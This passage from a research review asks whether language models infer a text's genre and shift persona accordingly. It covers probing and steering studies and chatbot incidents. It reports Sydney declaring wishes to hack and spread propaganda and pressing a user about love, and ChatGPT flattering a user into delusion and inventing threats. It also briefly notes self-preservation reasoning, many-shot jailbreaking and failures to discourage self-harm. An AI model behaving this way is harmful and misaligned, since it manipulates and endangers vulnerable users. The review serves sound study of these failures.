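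Another result fits the Bayesian account less well. Lu and colleagues turned each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used it to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The embedding predicted the reply's position well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but barely predicted the change since the previous reply, with an R² of 0.10. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. If each message added evidence to a running total, it should have predicted the change. The result suggests that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and that the model accumulates evidence poorly, if at all. However, users respond to what came before, so the latest message may carry some of the earlier evidence.

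The axis also gives little information about which character replaces the Assistant. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful responses after playing the demon. Genre inference would need a richer representation, because the genre is supposed to determine which character appears.

### Judging who wrote a text

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., June 2026) examines whether a model compares personas as a Bayesian would. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of the same 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, from librarian to dragon. The model then read each summary, either as one of the personas or as the plain Assistant, and answered whether the writer was itself or someone else. As the Assistant, it gave the answer "Me" an average probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's.

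Two measurements predicted how often the Assistant claimed text from each of the 22 personas. The first was the distance between a persona's average activations and the Assistant's in an early layer. The Assistant claimed text less often from personas that were farther away, with a correlation of −0.88. The second was the entropy gap. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and the gap is the model's entropy when it reads a persona's text as the Assistant minus its entropy when it reads the same text as that persona. The Assistant claimed text less often when the gap was larger, with a correlation of −0.81.

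These results suggest that the model compares likelihoods. Asvin G. calculated the likelihood ratio between each persona and the Assistant on that persona's own writing. The ratio rose with the distance between the two in the activations (a correlation of 0.73). So the arrangement of personas inside the network partly reflects how differently they write.

However, the model compared the entropies of the two relevant writers only for some personas. If it did so for all of them, a dragon judging a pirate's summary would compare its own entropy with the pirate's. The prediction held for personas close to the Assistant, such as the professor (a correlation of −0.81), but not for the pirate, the dragon or the wizard. Their claims were also lopsided. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability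 of only 0.30.

Asvin G. predicted these claims better by comparing each distinctive persona with the Assistant. For each text, he subtracted the persona's entropy from the Assistant's. He also tried 22 other personas in the Assistant's place, and the Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive judges. He suggests that a persona prompt shifts the activations away from the Assistant's, so the Assistant is the one alternative that the model can always reach.

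He proposed that explanation after the symmetric prediction had failed, and he did not test it directly. It is also narrower than the two-level formula, which requires a model to weigh many genres and many roles at once. A model that can only distinguish the current character from the Assistant could not tell a thriller from a tragedy. He writes that he did not causally identify the circuits that would prove the Bayesian account.

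The paper's data on surprise show that the model adjusts to a persona quickly. When the model reread answers it had written as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, its average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high under a plain assistant prompt as under the matching persona prompt. By token 80 the gap had narrowed considerably. Eighty tokens is about a paragraph, so a persona shift over many pages would need some further explanation, such as weaker cues.

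### Belief states in small networks

Unlike these studies, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) checked an internal representation against a known posterior. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models they had chosen, so they could calculate the correct posterior over the hidden states (the "belief state") after every token and look for it in the activations.

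One of their processes repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be either. Suppose a reader knows this cycle but not where in it the sequence began. Her belief state is three probabilities, one for each step that could come next. When she sees a digit, she multiplies each probability by the chance that its step would produce that digit, rescales the results to add up to 1, and shifts each one to the next step in the cycle.

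The fixed 0 always produces a 0, the fixed 1 never does, and the random digit does half the time. If the first digit is 0, multiplying these probabilities by the starting probability of 1/3 for each position gives 1/3, 0 and 1/6, which rescale to 2/3, 0 and 1/3. The next position is therefore the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
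|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the chance of a 0 is one half, but the beliefs differ. If a 0 does come next, the digit after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Similarly, a thriller and an office log could make the same word equally likely on the first page but make very different words likely by the tenth, so a model that must predict the whole text benefits from distinguishing them early.

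Another process has three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from activations, and found a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional activations with the same fractal shape. The shape disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. The network also represented distinctions that didn't immediately affect its output. In a process with 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token, distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) far better than distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31).

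The processes had only three to five states and two or three tokens, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use these representations to update. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, perform a partial form of Bayesian updating in parallel. This is a plausible way for a transformer to implement inference, at least in small networks.

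*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) concludes, much as Xie and colleagues do, that a network trained well on several separate sources has to infer from the context which source is active.

### Belief states in large models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six ordinary open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They wrote the output of 40 hidden Markov models as strings of the letters F, Q and V, and gave the language models 20,000 letters at a time. They had designed 30 of the 40 processes for the study, so those were unlikely to have appeared in the pretraining data.

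The task has two levels, like genre and role. A model has to work out which process is generating the letters and which state that process is in. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief state from the activations with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. Probes trained on shuffled beliefs recovered almost nothing.

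They also replaced the model's belief state at the last ten positions with one from a different sequence, and the predictions moved towards those that the inserted belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is the strongest evidence so far that something like a posterior inside an ordinary language model affects its output.

This evidence is less relevant to genre than it first appears. Balcells and colleagues took most of their measurements after the model's predictions had levelled off, when it had presumably identified the process, so the beliefs they recovered are about the state within a process. That state is more like a point in a plot than a genre. They also selected processes that models predict well. The models' final predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that remembers the last three to five letters, although their activations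 contained better information. A model may therefore estimate a hidden variable well but use the estimate poorly, as the larger models did with viewer types in BayesBench's film-rating task.

It is also hard to change a model's internal estimate without side effects. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's internal estimates of the mean lay along a curve. When they steered in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 and stopped halfway, the model predicted numbers centred on 500 but spread too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to the right value. The theatrical prose that Lu and colleagues got from strong steering could be a similar artefact, caused by activations that no real text would produce.

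Sarfati and colleagues also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers in a list. The model's estimate of the mean moved quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. If genre works like this, a page of server logs could quickly stop a model from predicting a thriller, but leave its predictions spread across several kinds of document for a while.

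For natural language, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) reports that large models show the same geometric patterns that accompany exact inference in small networks. The paper explicitly does not claim that these models compute true posteriors.

### Probing for genre itself

*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a direct search for genre. The researchers had a model read stories one sentence at a time and, after each sentence, rate from 0 to 10 how well a concept described the story so far. The concepts included emotions, such as happiness and fear, and genres, such as adventure. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so the result could change smoothly as the story went on.

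They then recorded the activations while the model read the story with no question attached, and trained linear probes to predict its ratings. The probes worked well on new stories. Genres that were close together in the ratings were also close together in the activations, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two sets of distances. So a model reading a story carries information about genre that changes from sentence to sentence, even when nobody has asked about it.

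In one example, adding the direction for happiness to the activations moved the story's ratings towards the happy region. This shows that the representation affects how the model rates a story, but the experiment did not test whether it affects which persona the model adopts. The ratings are also not probabilities, because a story can score highly on both adventure and horror, whereas the genre-inference hypothesis involves probabilities that sum to one across competing document types. Finally, the probes learned to predict the model's own ratings, so they measure how the model would rate a story's genre if prompted, which may not be the information it uses to predict the next word.

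Liu and colleagues disabled components that track how story-like a text is, but their work leaves the same gap. A search found no study that changed a model's representation of genre or fictionality and measured a change of persona. Such a study is the main evidence missing for the strongest form of the hypothesis.

Researchers could run the experiment on an open model. They could find the direction that separates thrillers from office records, using texts without any AI characters so that the direction couldn't encode a hostile machine, and then add it while the model handled the blackmail emails. If the hypothesis is right, blackmail should become more common even though the emails are the same. They should also run the reverse test, adding thriller cues to the emails while holding the genre projection at its original value with a method like capping. If the persona still shifts, the shift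 doesn't depend on that estimate of genre. Repeating both tests with the Assistant Axis in place of the genre direction would help show whether genre changes the persona or the persona changes the genre.

Researchers would have to try steering along several directions before concluding from a null result that genre has no effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions for truthfulness and sentiment, and in every model the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that worked best for steering.

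### Copying by induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They work with another attention head that records, at each position, which token came just before. Suppose a text contains "Captain Vane" and later reaches "Captain" again. The induction head finds "Vane", the token that followed the earlier "Captain", and raises the probability that it comes next. According to a survey by Zhou and colleagues, Olsson and others found that these heads form fairly abruptly early in training, and argue that they may be the main source of in-context learning in many models.

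Simple copying is an alternative explanation to genre inference, because it could keep up a menacing tone without any estimate of the document type. But copying can't produce a motive or a plan that appears nowhere in the text, and it doesn't easily explain why the models in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments answered new questions as the persona would.

A more elaborate version comes closer to inference. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The networks learned to count which tokens had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. For example, if there are three possible tokens and A has occurred seven times, it might have been followed by B five times and by C twice. A Bayesian with no initial preference among the tokens would then give B a probability of (5 + 1)/(7 + 3), or 60%, after the next A. The networks'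 predictions came close to this. Counting of this kind implements Bayesian inference over patterns of tokens in the prompt, but it doesn't use what the model learned about thrillers in pretraining.

### Task and function vectors

When a prompt contains examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, a model may condense them into a pattern of activations that later layers apply to the next input. Researchers call this pattern a task vector or function vector. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Todd and others, who traced the information about the task to a few attention heads.

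Personas could work the same way, with a few lines of dialogue producing a vector for "speak as a ruthless machine". The role vectors that Lu and colleagues extracted may be averages of such patterns. This mechanism could be compatible with genre inference, with the vector representing what the network has inferred about the document and a mixture of vectors representing uncertainty. But if the dialogue produces the persona vector directly, without any representation of genre in between, it is an alternative explanation.

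Another proposal in the survey, from Swaminathan and colleagues, explains in-context learning as retrieving a template learned in training and filling its slots with new tokens. They demonstrated this process in a different kind of sequence-learning model and argued that language models share it. A language model could retrieve a template for stories about a threatened machine and fill its slots with Alex and Summit Bridge. Such a template is closer to what the hypothesis means by a genre than the previous proposal is, but retrieving one requires no probabilities.

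### Drift away from the Assistant

A model might stop being the Assistant without inferring that it is anyone else in particular. One possible cause is attention decay. An attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over the earlier tokens. If it spread this evenly, a 200-token system prompt would receive 20% of the attention in a 1,000-token conversation and 2% in a 10,000-token one. Lu and colleagues cite Li and others, who found that models lose personas given in system prompts within a few turns and attributed the loss to attention decay.

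Unlike genre inference, pure drift predicts that persona shifts depend on a conversation's length and not its subject. In the simulated conversations, the coding conversations could run as long as the therapy ones but stayed close to the Assistant, which is evidence against pure drift. Drift could still contribute by weakening the model's hold on the Assistant persona, which would let genre cues have more effect, as a lower prior on the Assistant would.

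Researchers could separate drift from genre inference by comparing conversations of equal length that resemble a thriller, a romance and a ghost story. Drift would move all three to much the same place among the role vectors, while genre inference would move them to different places, even if they ended up equally far from the Assistant.

### Responses to learned phrases

Post-training rewards certain responses to certain prompts, and a model can learn to associate a response with wording that those prompts shared. That wording then produces the response in new situations. Refusals may work partly like this. Lu and colleagues cite a finding by Arditi and others that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations. A phrase that moved the activations along such a direction could change behaviour at once, without the model comparing hypotheses about the text.

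This mechanism is an alternative to genre inference in individual cases. It is one explanation of why deleting a passage from the system prompt removed the self-preservation reasoning in nostalgebraist's scenario. It also explains why, in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, an instruction not to adopt unexpected characters could bring back a trained persona. Describing a trigger phrase as a cue with a very large likelihood ratio adds nothing unless that cue combines with others as Bayes' rule requires.

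### Predictions compared

Tests that could separate these mechanisms have been run only in related settings. The evidence on traits a model was never shown comes mainly from fine-tuning, as in *Story Imprinting*, where a preference for spreadsheets extended to logic puzzles. For unseen genres, Xie and colleagues' small networks failed on new concepts, but the large models that Balcells and colleagues tested learned new processes after thousands of letters. The second result counts against the idea that a model can only choose from a fixed list of types.

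The story in the outbreak game still had an effect when codes replaced the names of actions. But personas that fine-tuning had tied to a particular prompt returned most readily when the new prompt resembled the original.

Lu and colleagues followed a conversation in which Qwen played an information broker involved in insider trading. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, which are evidence against that role, Qwen's projection returned to the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

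In the table, "partly tested" means that researchers have checked a prediction in settings like these, whether or not it held. No cell counts as fully tested, because nobody has run these checks on persona shifts caused only by a prompt's genre.

| Mechanism | Traits never shown | Unseen genres | Reworded cues | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre inference | Traits typical of the genre's characters appear (partly tested) | The model falls back on the nearest familiar genre (partly tested) | The shift survives if the meaning does (partly tested) | The shift reverses in proportion to the evidence (partly tested) |
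| Copying by induction heads | No change (untested) | Copying works as well as in familiar genres (partly tested) | The shift weakens because the tokens no longer match (untested) | New text gives the heads other patterns to copy (untested) |
| Task or function vectors | Traits appear if the same vector carries them (untested) | Little shift, or a blend of familiar vectors (untested) | The shift survives if the new wording produces the same vector (untested) | New examples replace the vector (untested) |
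| Drift away from the Assistant | The same traits appear whatever the genre (partly tested) | The shift is as large as in familiar genres (untested) | No effect (untested) | Ordinary requests restore the Assistant (partly tested) |
| Learned phrases | Only what training attached to the phrase appears (partly tested) | The shift occurs wherever the phrase does (untested) | The shift weakens as the wording departs from training (partly tested) | Little effect while the phrase remains (untested) |

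## Records of long conversations with deployed chatbots

Deployed chatbots have sometimes changed character over conversations much longer than those in most laboratory tests. People who read the transcripts have compared them to thrillers, science fiction and improvised theatre.

### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft gave testers a version of its Bing search engine with a chat feature built on OpenAI's technology. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for two hours on Valentine's Day. He told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots from other users who were testing its limits. His column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), gives the order of events.

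The chatbot began as a polite search assistant and declined to reveal its internal code name. Roose then introduced Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the mind that people hide, and pressed the chatbot to describe its own. It answered that its shadow self would be tired of its rules and want to be free, powerful and alive. Under further questioning, it expressed wishes to hack computers and spread propaganda. After about an hour, it announced that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Roose tried to change the subject, but for much of the next hour the chatbot kept returning to love and insisted that he was unhappily married. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice with links, then went back to asking for his love.

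Roose guessed that the model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his questions might have created a context that made unhinged answers likely. Under the genre-inference hypothesis, these guesses are parts of one explanation, in which the model inferred from his questions that the conversation was science fiction.

The declaration of love supports the genre explanation better than the dark wishes do. Roose had asked for dark wishes, so the chatbot may simply have complied. He had not asked for love and describes it as coming out of nowhere, so copying earlier wording can't easily account for it. But the genre explanation doesn't clearly predict love either, since a machine that longs to be human might fall in love, while one that dreams of stealing nuclear codes might as easily threaten its user. Some of the chatbot's character may also have come from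 training or hidden instructions. Sydney was the developers' code name, according to Fortune (2023), and other testers had met a chatbot that argued with them or threatened them.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, reported problems in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. Microsoft then capped sessions at five turns. A cap would help under almost any explanation of the problems, since it limits the evidence for a genre, the length of the context and the user's chances to push the model.

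### The recruiter and the formula

The best-documented case from 2025 is that of Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter who talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days. The New York Times analysed his transcript of more than 3,000 pages in an article that DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

Brooks began by asking about the number pi. When he expressed doubts about how physicists model the world, ChatGPT called the observation "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where ChatGPT went from fairly accurate to flattering. ChatGPT, which Brooks named Lawrence, later claimed that their new mathematics had broken standard encryption, and urged him to prevent a disaster by warning security agencies. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked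 for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, speculated that chatbots may have learned to hold users' attention by following the narrative arcs of thrillers, science fiction and film scripts. He had noticed that Lawrence often told Brooks to act at once because of a threat. The article also raises the possibility that the cliffhangers came from training the chatbot for engagement. OpenAI's safety research lead replied that the company optimises for users returning, not for long sessions.

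Toner called chatbots "improv machines" and said that advice to rest and call a friend would have been a lame answer at that point in the story. McGregor's *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023) had already applied the same comparison to the Sydney transcript. Both are expert interpretations, not tests of whether the model was tracking a genre.

In one small test, the reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from several points in the conversation, and both models continued it much as ChatGPT had. Each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages, so the behaviour didn't require a very long context. But when Brooks described the discovery to Gemini in a new chat, it put the chance that the discovery was real near zero. This suggests that the preceding dialogue mattered. Brooks was also asking a different question, though, whether the claims were true,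 and Gemini had given no earlier reply endorsing them.

### How a story could feed itself

A chatbot's replies become part of its context. Under the hypothesis, a dramatic reply is therefore evidence of a dramatic genre, which makes another dramatic reply more likely.

As an invented example, suppose a text could be an adventure story or an ordinary chat. A reply is dramatic 80% of the time in the story and 10% of the time in the chat. An excited user has already raised the probability of the story to 10%, and the user's later messages don't favour either reading. Each dramatic reply multiplies the odds on the story by 8, which adds about 2.1 to the log-odds, and each plain reply multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, which subtracts about 1.5.

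| Replies so far | Log-odds of the story | Probability of the story | Chance that the next reply is dramatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.2 | 10% | 17% |
| One dramatic | −0.1 | 47% | 43% |
| Two dramatic | 2.0 | 88% | 71% |
| Three dramatic | 4.0 | 98% | 79% |
| One plain | −3.7 | 2% | 12% |

About one conversation in twenty would open with three dramatic replies in a row, compared with one in two hundred if every reply had a fixed 17% chance of being dramatic.

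Even so, the loop does not make the average conversation more dramatic. After one reply, the probability of the story is 47% in 17% of conversations and about 2.4% in the other 83%, so the weighted average is still 10%. This constant average is the martingale property that Falck and colleagues tested. The loop only sorts conversations, and in the long run one in ten settles into the story and the rest into ordinary chat.

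A general drift towards drama therefore needs another cause. Users may answer drama with more drama, which gives the model new evidence about the genre. The model may also give too much weight to its own sentences, in which case it would fail the martingale test.

### Measuring the loop in real logs

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, estimated a similar loop from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each of 390,447 messages endorsed a delusion, leaving out jokes and fiction. The researchers then modelled the log-odds of a delusional message as a baseline plus the influence of earlier delusional messages, which fades with each turn the influenced speaker takes.

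| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 |

The chatbot's baseline log-odds were −2.57, a probability of about 7%. A delusional message from the user would raise that to about 96% before its influence faded, and one from the chatbot itself would raise it to about 21%. But the user's influence is nearly gone after two turns, while the influence of the chatbot's own messages accumulates. If every reply endorsed a delusion, their combined influence would reach about four times that of a single reply. On average across the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences, at 1.09.

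This is the best quantitative evidence for a loop, though it doesn't show that genre drives the loop. A chatbot's tendency to stay consistent, or merely to stay on the same topic, would produce the same pattern. The fading also looks more like the short memory in the coin experiments than like exact Bayesian updating. The labelling may have inflated the result too, because the labelling model saw the three preceding messages, and a delusional one could have influenced how it judged the next.

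Mehta and colleagues found that a model in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted much better than one in which chatbots did not affect users. They caution that such dependence over time does not prove causation, since something outside the chat could affect both.

### *The Storyteller in the Model*

Rigby and colleagues argue more broadly in their July 2026 paper that the story patterns models absorb from human writing grow stronger as a conversation lengthens. The paper reviews studies found by searching for the keywords "AI" and "Human Writing", and it proposes experiments to test the idea but does not run them.

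Rigby and colleagues' evidence on escalation is weak. They describe a "ratchet effect" in which drift from the user's intent becomes steadily harder to correct, but they cite only an evaluation of sentiment analysis and a survey of research on emotion, and they report nothing from either about long conversations. Many-shot jailbreaking is better evidence. But the examples in such a prompt directly demonstrate the behaviour the attacker wants, so the result shows that the effect of examples builds up over a prompt, not that a developing plot has a similar effect. Rigby and colleagues concede that no study they reviewed isolates the storytelling mechanism in long exchanges.

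They say it would count against their account if, for example, scores for archetypes such as hero, antagonist and underdog did not rise steadily with conversation depth. Their proposed study would compare sessions of 1–5, 6–15 and 16 or more turns, and check whether something else had displaced the user's original purpose by the end.

A positive result would still be ambiguous, because a model that flatters users could also cast them as heroes more and more often. Users also decide when to stop, so the long sessions may be those that were already dramatic. Randomly assigning session length would solve this selection problem but would not rule out flattery.

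### Three other readings of the transcripts

Training that rewards agreement explains much of the Brooks case. People rate flattering replies highly, as Toner pointed out, so a model can learn to flatter. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 users, largely the same material that Mehta and colleagues used. In 37.5% of chatbot messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Such training doesn't explain Sydney's behavior well, because Sydney contradicted Roose about his own marriage. It also doesn't easily explain why Lawrence invented a threat when praise would have pleased Brooks, although Brooks had wondered aloud whether he had attracted attention.

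Safeguards could also weaken as the context grows. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from people who had been harmed in delusional conversations with chatbots, and had current models write the next reply. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when the context included 350 more of the preceding messages. Those messages came from the same delusional conversations, so they added troubling content as well as length. Replacing them with 350 messages about recipes or spreadsheets would separate the two effects. If length alone weakens safeguards, the failure rate should still rise.

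The third possibility is that the user steered the chatbot, as Roose admitted doing. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages if the user had just done so. One user had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into new conversations, which is close to an explicit instruction to play a character. Another began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. This case looks more like genre inference, but the clearest documented change is in the user's beliefs.

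Researchers can control for steering by fixing the user's side of the conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave fifteen models the same 30 scripted messages from a user sliding into psychosis, and describes four different trajectories of model behaviour. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested models at the first message of a conversation, after 50 turns and after 116. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini scored worse on safety than the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The user's words therefore don't determine the outcome by themselves, and training matters a great deal. Models also differed when continuing the same histories in *DelusionEval*, where Claude Opus 4.7's rates across four measures of delusional content ranged from 12% to 52% and Grok 4.20's from 62% to 85%.

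None of these designs isolates genre. An experiment that did could start from a real log, keep the user's messages and the length fixed, and rewrite only the chatbot's earlier replies. One version would be sober, a second would flatter the user without any plot, and a third would add a thriller plot, with threats and secret missions, but no more flattery than the second. If the chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones, the sober version should make the next reply plainer. If genre matters beyond agreement, only the thriller should lead the model to invent new dangers that the user has not mentioned, such as surveillance. Replacing the thriller with a romance would then show whether the model follows the particular genre or just becomes more dramatic.

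### What selected transcripts leave out

The published transcripts are selected at nearly every stage. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, many from a support group, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The chatbot claimed sentience in 21.2% of its messages, but this figure comes from conversations that had already gone wrong, and there is no comparison group to show how often the same behaviour occurs harmlessly. Roose's chat was also unusually long, since Microsoft reported that only about 1% of Bing conversations reached 50 messages.

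Selecting for length adds another bias. Moore and colleagues found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. In the invented example, one conversation in ten becomes a story. If stories were ten times as likely as other conversations to pass 100 messages, they would make up 53% of the conversations that did, even though length had caused none of them. Readers who look for a plot will usually find one, because any escalating conversation with a threat in it resembles a thriller in hindsight.

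The same selection leaves out recoveries, which are unlikely to reach a newspaper. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports 56 test conversations of 20 turns each. Raters noted that GPT-4o went from encouraging overwork to giving instructions for dangerous rituals in one conversation, while in another it calmed the user, encouraged sleep and suggested outside help. The two conversations ran through different interfaces, so the difference may not be due to chance.

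*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has established that chatbots cause the condition. Estimating how often it occurs would require a random sample of long conversations, including uneventful ones, and only the chatbot companies have those records. Moore and colleagues ask the companies to share anonymised records with outside researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.
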